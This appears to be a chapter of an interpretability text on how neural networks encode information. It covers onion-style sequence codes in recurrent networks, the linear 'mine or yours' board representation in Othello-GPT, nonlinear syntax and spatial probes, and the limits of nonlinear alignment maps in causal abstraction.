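Let the tokens A, B and C be the perpendicular vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A network stores the first token of a sequence at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01, and adds the results. Each order of the three tokens then has its own state:

| Order | State | Middle token |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | (1, 0.1, 0.01) | B |
| A C B | (1, 0.01, 0.1) | C |
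| B A C | (0.1, 1, 0.01) | A |
| B C A | (0.01, 1, 0.1) | C |
| C A B | (0.1, 0.01, 1) | A |
| C B A | (0.01, 0.1, 1) | B |

Decoding (0.1, 1, 0.01) starts with the largest coordinate, which belongs to B. Subtracting B at scale 1 leaves (0.1, 0, 0.01), in which A is largest. Subtracting A at scale 0.1 leaves (0, 0, 0.01), which is C at scale 0.01. The order was B, A, C.

No linear readout can identify the middle token for all six orders. Such a readout scores each token by a weighted sum of the coordinates plus an offset, and selects the token with the highest score. If one were correct for all six orders, then swapping the names A and B in both the states and the scores would also give a correct readout, because the swap only permutes the six orders. The same holds for all six ways of relabelling the tokens.

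Next, average the weights and offsets of these six readouts. For any given order, the middle token has the highest score in each of them, so it also has the highest average score. The averaged readout must therefore be right every time too. But it treats all three tokens alike. Each token's score has the same weight p on its own coordinate, the same weight q on the other two, and the same offset r. The three coordinates always add up to 1.11, so a token stored at scale a gets the score

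pa + q(1.11 − a) + r = (p − q)a + a constant.

If p is larger than q, the score rises with scale and the readout picks the first token. If p is smaller, the readout picks the last token, and if they are equal, all three tokens tie. The readout never picks the middle token, so no readout can be right for all six orders.

A linear readout can get at most four of the six orders right, for example by answering A if B's coordinate is large, C if it is very small, and B otherwise. Each token is the right answer for two orders, so a readout that got five right would have to get both orders right for at least two tokens. If those tokens are A and B, it answers B at both A B C and C B A, and because it is linear, it also answers B everywhere on the line between them. It likewise answers A everywhere on the line between B A C and C A B. These lines cross at (0.1, 0.1, 0.91), where the readout can't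 give both answers.

When there are more symbols than positions, a linear readout cannot recover the last token either. Absent symbols have a scale of zero, so a score that falls with scale is highest for one of them instead of the last token. In the task with 30 symbols, a linear readout could recover only the first token from a pure onion representation.

A nonlinear readout can easily solve the three-token example by looking for the coordinate between 0.05 and 0.5. Repeated tokens make this harder. If B comes second and third, its coordinate is 0.11, and the readout has to recover both positions from the digits. This is close to packing several values into one number, which Elhage and colleagues thought networks were unlikely to do, partly because unpacking the values takes work.

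In the repeat task, unpacking the stored sequence takes almost no extra computation. Csordás and colleagues showed this with a toy model that adds tokens to its state at scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on. When the repeat phase begins, the scales restart as negatives, at −1, −0.4, −0.16 and so on. Feeding an output back in then subtracts that token at the same scale at which it was stored, which leaves the next token as the largest. The ratio between successive scales has to be below one half so that the first remaining token outweighs all the later ones together, even if they are all the same symbol. The toy model learned only its token vectors and its output layer, and all five training runs reached perfect accuracy.

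### Probes that peel

Csordás and colleagues also trained several probes to read the whole sequence from the final state. The linear probe and a nonlinear probe, a small neural network, predicted the tokens at all positions at once. Two GRU probes produced the tokens one by one, only one of which received its previous outputs as input. The onion probe identified the strongest token, subtracted that token's learned vector at the scale for its position, and repeated the process. The table compares these probes on 64-unit networks.

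| Probe | Networks with feedback | Networks without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1% | 89% |
| Ordinary nonlinear | 4% | 95% |
| GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 97% | 96% |

These figures must count whole sequences, since guessing a single token would succeed one time in 30, or about 3%. So the linear probe that scored 1% may well have decoded the first token correctly and failed on the rest.

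The nonlinear probe's 4% is the most troubling result in this case. In the weekday example, a researcher who suspected a curved representation could have got the right answer by switching to a nonlinear probe. Here the switch would have gained three percentage points, and the two failed probes would have looked like good evidence that the network hadn't stored the sequence. The same two probes read 89% and 95% of sequences from networks of the same size without feedback, so they weren't simply too weak for the task. On the onion networks, the only probes that succeeded were the two that could take account of each token before reading the next.

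A large enough nonlinear probe could still read the whole sequence in a single pass, because peeling is a function of the state and the probe could compute all its steps internally. The experiment shows that a small probe, trained in the usual way, didn't learn to do this. The onion probe is also less specific than its name suggests, since it reads networks without feedback just as well.

### A code that linear methods can edit

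Linear probes can't read an onion representation, but a researcher can edit it by addition. The state is a sum with one term for each token, so replacing a term leaves the others unchanged. This illustrates the distinction Garg and colleagues draw between linear representation and linear accessibility. The onion representation fits Olah's broader definition of linearity, except that a longer vector means an earlier position instead of a more intense feature.

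Csordás and colleagues didn't train an SAE, but one might do better than a linear probe on the three-token example. It could learn A, B and C as its directions and reconstruct B A C with coefficients of 0.1 for A, 1 for B and 0.01 for C. The sizes of the coefficients would then give the order, but someone who read them as intensities would conclude that the text is mostly about B and hardly about C. In a longer sequence, the SAE would probably drop the weakest tokens.

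Tensor product representations, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, give a more general test for when a linear readout works. Each token has a vector f and each position has a vector r, and the network stores a sequence as the sum of their products, f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear operation recovers the token at any position exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In a pure onion, the position vectors are the numbers 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which are multiples of one another, so the condition fails.

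Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted this formula to recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. Linear probes read simple recurrent networks almost perfectly but did worse at some positions in two gated kinds, GRUs and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs). When the formula's approximation replaced the network's own state, the network still produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average. Zhang and McCoy conclude that tensor products can describe codes like the one Csordás and colleagues found. But the formula covers both onions and codes with separate subspaces, so a good fit doesn't show which kind a network has. Zhang and McCoy's networks had 256 units, a size at which Csordás and colleagues found subspaces for pairs.

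### English words in an LSTM

The one direct follow-up, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the pure onion is an idealisation. It studied an LSTM that had learned to repeat the 30,000 most common English words phoneme by phoneme, whereas Csordás and colleagues had used random sequences.

Momeni and colleagues measured how much each phoneme changed the network's state. The changes got smaller towards the end of the word, as the onion hypothesis predicts. In untrained networks of the same design they stayed the same size, so the decline came from training. The direction of the change also depended on the phoneme's position. The same phoneme changed the state in nearly the same direction at neighbouring positions, but in nearly perpendicular directions at positions far apart. If the network followed the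 onion hypothesis exactly, these directions would all be parallel. Momeni and colleagues call the combination of shrinking and turning a spiral.

They then tried to turn real words into invented ones, or invented words into real ones, by replacing one phoneme in the state. The table shows how often the network produced the intended word.

| Intervention | Real to invented | Invented to real |
|---|---|---|
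| Subspaces for single positions | 0% | 10% |
| Subspaces for pairs of positions | 17% | 23% |
| Onion | 63% | 90% |
| Spiral | 72% | 93% |

The spiral intervention outperformed the onion intervention with fewer learned parameters. Most of its advantage was at later positions, where the scales are too close together to separate the phonemes well. Adding rotation to a purely shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%. A formula that changes the scale by a constant amount per position, with no exponential term, did about as well as the onion formula (66% against 65%), so there is little evidence that this network has the exponentially spaced layers that give the onion its name.

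Momeni and colleagues take the failure of the subspace swaps to mean that positions don't have their own subspaces. The evidence for this is weaker than in the GRU study. When both words were real, the swaps worked 57% of the time for single positions and 70% for pairs, while the onion and spiral interventions both worked more than 99% of the time. The spiral intervention's success rate rose from 72% to 87% when the researchers excluded invented words containing runs of three phonemes that never occur in the training words. Some of the failures may therefore occur because the intervention requires sequences that the network has learned to treat as unlikely.

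The original onion intervention could not have detected a turn of this kind, because its separate decay rate for each coordinate also lets a token's direction drift with position. It is therefore unclear how far the GRUs' onion codes rely on magnitude alone. A spiral would also make the effect of network size less abrupt. If the turn per position grows with the number of units, a large network would give each position a nearly perpendicular direction, which is the linear code that Csordás and colleagues found at 1,024 units. Momeni and colleagues, who studied a single trained network, propose testing this next.

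The researchers also looked for the pattern in recordings from the auditory cortex of people listening to short sentences. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in a word, even among phonemes that were about equally predictable. This result is a correlation, and the recordings contained too few repetitions to test for a rotation.

### Evidence from larger models

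Csordás and colleagues give several reasons why onion representations might not matter much in practice. The task was simple, and there were only two network sizes, both small, at which they found no solution other than the onion. The code also suits only sequences that a network reads out in forward or reverse order. To get the fifth item, a network must first remove the four above it.

Numerical precision also limits the number of layers. Many networks use a 16-bit format in which numbers just above 1 come in steps of about 0.008, so adding anything below 0.004 has no effect. At the toy model's ratio of 0.4, the eighth and ninth tokens have scales of 0.0016 and 0.0007, so adding them to a coordinate already near 1 would not change it. The GRUs nevertheless learned onions easily in this format. Csordás and colleagues suspect that many coordinates store the same information redundantly.

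On the other side, they argue that large language models may be under the same pressure to compress, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into a comparatively small residual stream. They did not test for onion representations in transformers or in state-space models, the newer recurrent networks that compete with transformers. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have done so. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists a GRU as the only kind of model with an onion representation. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it favours directions over scales.

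The best-known state-space model is Mamba. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how small Mamba models recall facts from a list of keys and values, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7". The models store these facts by direction. For each fact, the model adds the product of a value vector and a key vector to its state. A query then retrieves the value whose key matches it, because the vectors for different keys are nearly perpendicular. But the task requires recalling facts in any order, which an onion representation doesn't allow, so the result is little evidence of how Mamba would store a list it had to repeat.

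*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025) studied Mamba language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The models kept early items in a small set of persistent channels, which resemble the dedicated coordinates of the large GRUs, and gave more weight to recent items through exponential decay. This decay could produce an onion representation with the newest item at the largest scale, but it occurs in any network that gradually forgets, so it doesn't show that the model uses scale to tell positions apart.

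Transformers have less need for such a code because attention lets them fetch earlier tokens separately. They could still support one, since the rescaling before each layer preserves the ratios between the parts of an activation, and an onion depends only on those ratios. The onion probe included the same kind of rescaling, which made it train faster.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tests a related idea, that attention heads might encode a token's position in the magnitude of their output. The correlation between position and magnitude was at most 0.31. The heads instead encoded position as a smooth curve in two dimensions. This test did not address how a model stores a list of tokens.

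Magnitude affects some of what transformers compute. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) moved the activations of Pythia-410M by a fixed distance, either by rescaling or by rotating them. For small moves, rotating harmed the model's general predictions up to 43 times as much as rescaling did. For a larger move, rescaling cut accuracy on subject–verb agreement by 20 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for rotating. The pattern was different in models with another kind of normalisation. These experiments changed the length of the whole activation, so they can't show whether parts of it have different scales.

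The most relevant evidence on language models comes from the tensor product studies. McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to seven language models, and could edit a sentence's representation so that the model treated "clever" as describing the lawyer instead of the doctor. As with the recurrent networks, the fit alone doesn't rule out an onion. But Zhang and McCoy also trained linear probes on sentences such as "the linguist will see the student", using the activation at the full stop in three models with 8 to 20 billion parameters. The subject and object came from the same list of 77 occupations, and the probes identified both with high accuracy. If the models had distinguished the two nouns by scale alone, a linear probe could have identified only the stronger one. This is evidence against a pure onion for short sentences, but it doesn't cover longer lists, where a model has to fit more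 into one activation.

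## Othello boards: a representation that only looked nonlinear

In the smallest recurrent networks, linear probes and ordinary nonlinear probes both failed to read the stored sequence. A transformer trained on the board game Othello represented the board linearly, but linear probes failed to read it because researchers had trained them to predict the wrong variable. Nonlinear probes succeeded, so the representation at first seemed nonlinear.

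### The case for a nonlinear board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Knowing which squares are black requires working through the whole game, because a single move can flip discs far from where it lands.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. The training data consisted of 20 million games of random legal moves, with each move given as one of 60 arbitrary tokens and no information about the board or the rules. The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy, because a second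 network, trained without any games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were 77 to 80% accurate, depending on the layer, not much better than the 71 to 73% they reached on an untrained network. A small neural network used as a probe reached 98.3%. A strong probe may learn to compute the board state itself, but this one reached no more than 75% on the untrained network, so it must have relied on something produced by training. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

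They also tested whether the network uses the board. They picked a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's prediction for that square changed to a different colour, repeating this through the later layers. They then compared the N legal moves on the changed board with the network's top N predictions and counted the mistakes. The average number of mistakes fell from 2.68 without the intervention to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

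### Mine or yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. Their linear probes predicted whether each square held a disc of the player about to move ("mine"), a disc of the opponent ("yours") or nothing. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black, white or empty scored between 62 and 75%.

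Nanda's post *actually othello gpt has a linear emergent world* traces the idea to looking at single neurons. One neuron in layer 5 responded on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black normally plays the odd-numbered moves, so in both cases D1 held the opponent's disc and E2 the mover's own. Nanda then trained one linear probe to distinguish black from white on odd moves and another to do so on even moves. Both were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact opposites.

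In hindsight, the new labels suit the task. Othello's rules treat the players alike, so if every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's. A network that represents discs relative to the player whose turn it is can therefore use the same weights to predict moves for both sides. Before the result was known, however, Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing colours from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote both papers, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear.

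Pranjal Garg later ran linear and nonlinear probes with both sets of labels in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026). The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Labels | Study | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Nanda and colleagues | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Nanda and colleagues | 99.6% | not reported |
| Black, white or empty | Garg | 74.5% | 89.2% |
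| Mine, yours or empty | Garg | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The nonlinear probe had no advantage over a linear one when the squares were labeled "mine or yours". Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the earlier studies used, which probably explains the 89.2%. The same data were enough for a linear probe to read "mine or yours" almost perfectly.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the interventions. They flipped a disc by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly below the earlier method's 0.12. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 mistakes compared with 0.11.

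Li and colleagues' interventions were therefore good evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, but they couldn't show that this representation is nonlinear. When black is about to move, changing the activations until a nonlinear probe classifies a square as "black" amounts to pushing them towards "mine". The interventions' success misled even Nanda, a sceptic, who counted it as moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation.

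Further work supports the linear account. Some attention heads in Othello-GPT attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that after the "mine or yours" probe directions were removed from layer 5, a newly trained linear probe reached only 33% accuracy, the level of random guessing, down from 99.4%. The layer therefore seems to hold no second linear copy of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding in a separately trained network, and linear probes could read it even in a one-layer version.

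### Why no straight line could find the colour

A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black (t = +1) | player to move (m = +1) | black |
| Black (t = +1) | opponent (m = −1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | player to move (m = +1) | white |
| White (t = −1) | opponent (m = −1) | black |

This pattern is an exclusive-or: the disc is black when m and t have the same sign and white when their signs differ. Suppose a linear probe computes the score am + bt + c and classifies the disc as black when the score is above some threshold. The scores for the two black rows are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. The scores for the two white rows also add up to 2c. If both black scores were above the threshold and both white scores below it, the black sum would be larger than the white sum. The sums are equal,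 so no choice of weights works.

The best line gets three of the four rows right, but training doesn't find it. Training usually minimises a smooth penalty for confident mistakes. If the four rows are equally common, the minimum is at a = b = 0, where the probe gives black and white equal probability on every row. So a probe trained this way should learn nothing about colour.

This fits the probes' scores. The board starts with four discs and gains one per move, so an average of about 47% of squares are empty over a whole game. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 47 + 53/2 = 73.5% of the time. The linear probes scored about 75%, which means they detected almost perfectly which squares were occupied but did little better than chance on the colours of the discs.

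Garg reached a similar conclusion with a baseline classifier that didn't use the network. Its inputs were which player had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, and it did not compute any flips. It was 80% accurate at labeling squares as black, white or empty, which was better than the linear probe. At labeling them as mine, yours or empty, the same kind of classifier was 81% accurate and the linear probe was 99% accurate, so the network must track the flips.

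The argument in the table assumes that the activations contain only m and t. A network could also compute their product and store it along a third direction, where a linear probe could read black or white directly. The low scores show that Othello-GPT doesn't do this to any useful extent.

### Choosing the variable

When a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, the network may linearly encode a different variable, from which the nonlinear probe calculates the labelled one. A linear search can therefore give a false negative because of its labels alone, even if the representation is linear. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white would have concluded that Othello-GPT barely tracks colour, although the network stores that information linearly. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. People see the board in terms of black and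 white, and the probe's score gave no sign that another description would work better.

It is harder to say when a new label is legitimate. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. If researchers may choose the variable after seeing the data, they can call almost any code linear. Lee and colleagues propose naming the feature in advance, and they cite Othello to show how much depends on the choice of feature.

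For Othello, the "mine or yours" labels have support beyond probe accuracy. The symmetry of the rules gives a reason to expect them, individual neurons and attention heads match them, and adding a single vector changes the predicted moves as expected. New labels for an onion representation would need similar support. The scale at which a recurrent network stores token A is also a linear variable, but finding which token came second still requires converting the scales into an order.

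Even when the probes use the right variable, the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about move 30 onwards, Othello-GPT often settles on the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes can read the full board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain. Interventions late in the game left only 0.11 mistakes on average, compared with 1.99 without them, so the network still uses the board at that stage. The separate probes for each square also miss some structure. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that square and colour are distinct concepts, which independent linear probes treat as unrelated labels.

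A readable board doesn't guarantee that a network understands the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) showed that linear probes on Othello-GPT can also separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three ways of breaking the rules. But it cites earlier work on a version trained on championship games, which could accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small share of that version's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid.

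### Distances in a syntax tree

The gravity example has a close counterpart in language. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the chef cooked dinner", "chef" and "dinner" attach to "cooked", and "the" attaches to "chef", so "the" is three steps from "dinner". A weighted sum of the differences between two words' activations cannot give this distance, because reversing the order of subtraction changes the sign of the sum, while the distance stays the same.

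In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which learns a linear map B and compares the squared distance between the mapped words, ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖², with the number of steps between them in the tree. Squaring makes an exact match possible if each link in the tree has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. For example, if "cooked" is at (0, 0, 0), "chef" at (1, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 1, 0) and "dinner" at (0, 0, 1), the straight-line distance from "the" to "dinner" is √3, and its square is 3, the number of steps. The positions are linear in the activations, but the tree appears only in the squared distances between them.

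White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, asked whether a nonlinear version would do better. They used activations from multilingual BERT, an older transformer that reads text in many languages, and replaced the distance with one based on a radial basis function (RBF):

distance² = 2 − 2 exp( −‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ² ).

This probe has no more parameters than the linear one, so its size doesn't explain its better results. The table shows the percentage of links in the tree that each probe recovered.

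| Probe | Basque | English | Finnish | Korean | Tamil | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.4 | 58.0 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| RBF | 61.0 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 61.7 |

White and colleagues took the improvement to mean that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They suggested that the RBF probe succeeds because its formula resembles the one BERT's attention heads use to compare words. In *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, Pal and Pawar (2024) simplified the design and also found that an RBF probe worked better than a linear one on BERT.

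However, the formula doesn't support White and colleagues' conclusion. For any map B, the RBF distance rises whenever the ordinary distance does. The algorithm that rebuilds the tree joins words by their shortest predicted distances, so only the order of those distances matters. A linear probe with the same B as the RBF probe would therefore recover the same tree. The improvement shows that training found a better linear map, not that a linear map can't recover the tree.

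White and colleagues' explanation of a weaker result shows how this could happen. The RBF distance levels off for words far apart, so training concentrates on close neighbours, which matter most for finding links. On a measure that counts all pairs of words, the RBF probe beat the linear one in three languages and did worse in the other three. A polynomial version, which can change the order of distances, recovered more links than the linear probe only in English and Tamil.

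### Spatial relations in language models

Recent studies of spatial variables have compared linear and nonlinear probes directly and found little difference between them. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations, in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, and nonlinear probes did no better. Since the sentence names the relation, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above", even if the language model had no model of space.

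Tehenan and colleagues also tested whether the directions combine, so that "above" plus "left" points towards "diagonally above and to the left". The average cosine similarity over four such combinations was 0.99 in the leading principal components but only 0.40 in the full activation space, so most of what distinguishes these phrases lies outside the leading components.

*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. Its prompts describe someone turning left or right several times and seeing an object after each turn, and the model has to predict what the person sees after the last one. In Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, linear probes read the direction and angle of each turn, which the prompt states, with over 99% accuracy in most layers. At every layer, they poorly read the direction the person ends up facing,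 which has to be worked out from all the turns. Nonlinear probes led to the same conclusions in preliminary experiments, so Yang and colleagues kept the linear ones.

This differs from the first Othello result, where the nonlinear probe's success showed that the information was there. The two models also answered only 19% and 49% of the questions correctly, so they may not track the direction well. But people chose absolute direction as the variable, just as they chose black and white. The counterpart of "mine or yours" would be where each object lies relative to the current view, which the probes didn't test.

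In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to predict the coordinates of named places from Llama 2's activations. Garg compared their scores with a baseline that used only the spelling of the names. For places around the world, the baseline's R² was 0.61, well below the probes' 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion one. For places in New York City, the baseline scored 0.33, while the probes scored 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. We therefore can't tell from the New York scores whether the probes found a map of the city or relied on clues such as borough names and street numbers.

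## Why more powerful probes do not settle the matter

In Othello-GPT, a nonlinear probe recovered the colours that a linear one missed, but on onion codes an ordinary nonlinear probe failed too. A more powerful probe might succeed there, but a powerful enough one can work out the answer itself. If every text has its own activation, the activation identifies the text, and a large enough probe can compute from it anything that follows from the text. Such a probe could determine whether the number of words is prime, even if the language model never computes the word count.

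Interventions test whether the network uses what a probe finds. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions have the same weakness as probes if researchers put no limit on how they read the activations.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a theoretical foundation for interpretability. An algorithm here is a set of variables and the rules that connect them. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states translate into values of those variables, and if changing a variable has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

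Suppose a task presents four objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For A A B C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is no. If the first result is replaced with the one from D E F F, where the first pair doesn't match, both results are false and the algorithm answers yes. If a network follows this algorithm, copying the right part of its activations for D E F F into its run on A A B C should also change its answer to yes.

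To locate that part, researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They assign some of the new coordinates to each variable. If h is the activation for A A B C and h* the one for D E F F, the intervention replaces h with

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h), with the variable's coordinates copied from φ(h*) ),

and the network continues from h′. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers train φ to raise this share while keeping the network's weights fixed, then measure it on new inputs.

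φ is usually a rotation, like the one Csordás and colleagues used to look for a subspace for each position. This is less restrictive than a linear probe because a variable can have several coordinates. A rotation could isolate the plane of the weekday circle or the six dimensions of Haiku's character count, whatever shape lies inside them, but not the second token of a pure onion code, which shares its directions with the other tokens. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, so a researcher who suspects such a code could use a nonlinear map.

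### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
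- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter et al. proved that the second assumption holds with probability one for transformers with random initial weights, if rounding is ignored. They also found that no two of 1.28 million inputs produced the same activation in a small trained network. The third assumption can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but seems to hold in practice. The theorem covers only interventions that insert values the network or algorithm can itself produce.

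The proof uses φ as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activation, φ can give every input a different number in every new coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the input, and with it the value of every variable in the algorithm. A swap creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, such as one coordinate from D E F F and the rest from A A B C. The inverse map φ⁻¹ must send this combination to some activation, and we are free to pick one from which the network answers yes, as the algorithm does. Making such a choice for every combination gives an accuracy of 100%. The algorithm is then computed by φ, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer.

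The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but the map may be far too complicated to learn from data. Sutter et al. describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, so the theorem's practical importance depends on their experiments.

### Fitting networks that can't do the task

The nonlinear maps were reversible neural networks of various sizes. The experiments tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on short texts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second.

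A model with random initial weights can't do this task, but the nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on random models of every size. Guessing between the two names would give about 50%. The two smallest models couldn't do the task even after training, and the maps still aligned them with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% on the largest model at every stage of training, although that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the maps' success on models that can't.

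On the task with two pairs of objects, the most complex map scored over 80% on a small random network. In a trained network, linear maps were much worse at finding the two variables in the third layer than in the first two, while a nonlinear map scored almost perfectly in all three. Using the nonlinear map therefore removed the evidence about where the network stores the variables.

Sutter et al. also tested networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to evaluate "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether a pair of objects matches. A network can compute this as written, or as "Q and (P or R)". They trained one network to use the first form. With linear maps, the first form scored almost perfectly from the second layer on and the second form scored about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. The same happened in a network trained to use the second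 form. Both networks had learned to keep the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which suits linear maps. So the experiment shows that a difference found with linear maps can disappear with nonlinear ones, but it doesn't test linear maps on a nonlinear code.

Maps trained in practice are still less powerful than those in the theorem. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first object into a variable, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The nonlinear map could fit this algorithm on 1,000 training examples but not on 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity.

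The perfect scores on random language models also depended on testing with names used in training. When Sutter et al. used one set of names to train the maps and another to test them, they could no longer align the random 410-million-parameter model with the algorithm. On the trained model, the nonlinear map remained perfect and the linear one was fairly accurate.

### Which maps to allow

Sutter et al. call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss codes such as the onion. If they allow any map, they can find every algorithm in every network, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses it. They can choose a map of intermediate complexity, but no principle determines how complex it should be.

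For the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training along with the model's performance. This made Sutter et al. lean towards the linear hypothesis, but they say they couldn't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have partly learned the task. Sutter et al. recommend using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise studying how accuracy changes with the map's complexity.

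Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They compare it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some map gives the right control over its output, but the algorithm may still explain the network's behaviour poorly. A good explanation also predicts behaviour on new inputs, which a map that has memorised a list of names can't do.

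Testing on new inputs would have exposed the false match in the random language model, but it wouldn't have decided between the linear and nonlinear maps for the trained model, where both did well. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, but they note that most of the research assumes linear maps, which weakens this evidence.

Another way to limit a map is to commit to a specific code, as Csordás and colleagues did with their formula for the onion. Such a formula can't serve as a lookup table, so its success is stronger evidence about the network. But with this approach, researchers can only test for codes they have already thought of.

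### Control tasks

Researchers had faced the same choice with ordinary probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. For a probe that identifies parts of speech, they gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. "Cat" might always have label 7, for example. Since the labels have no linguistic meaning, the probe has to memorise them. They defined

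selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes with similar accuracy.

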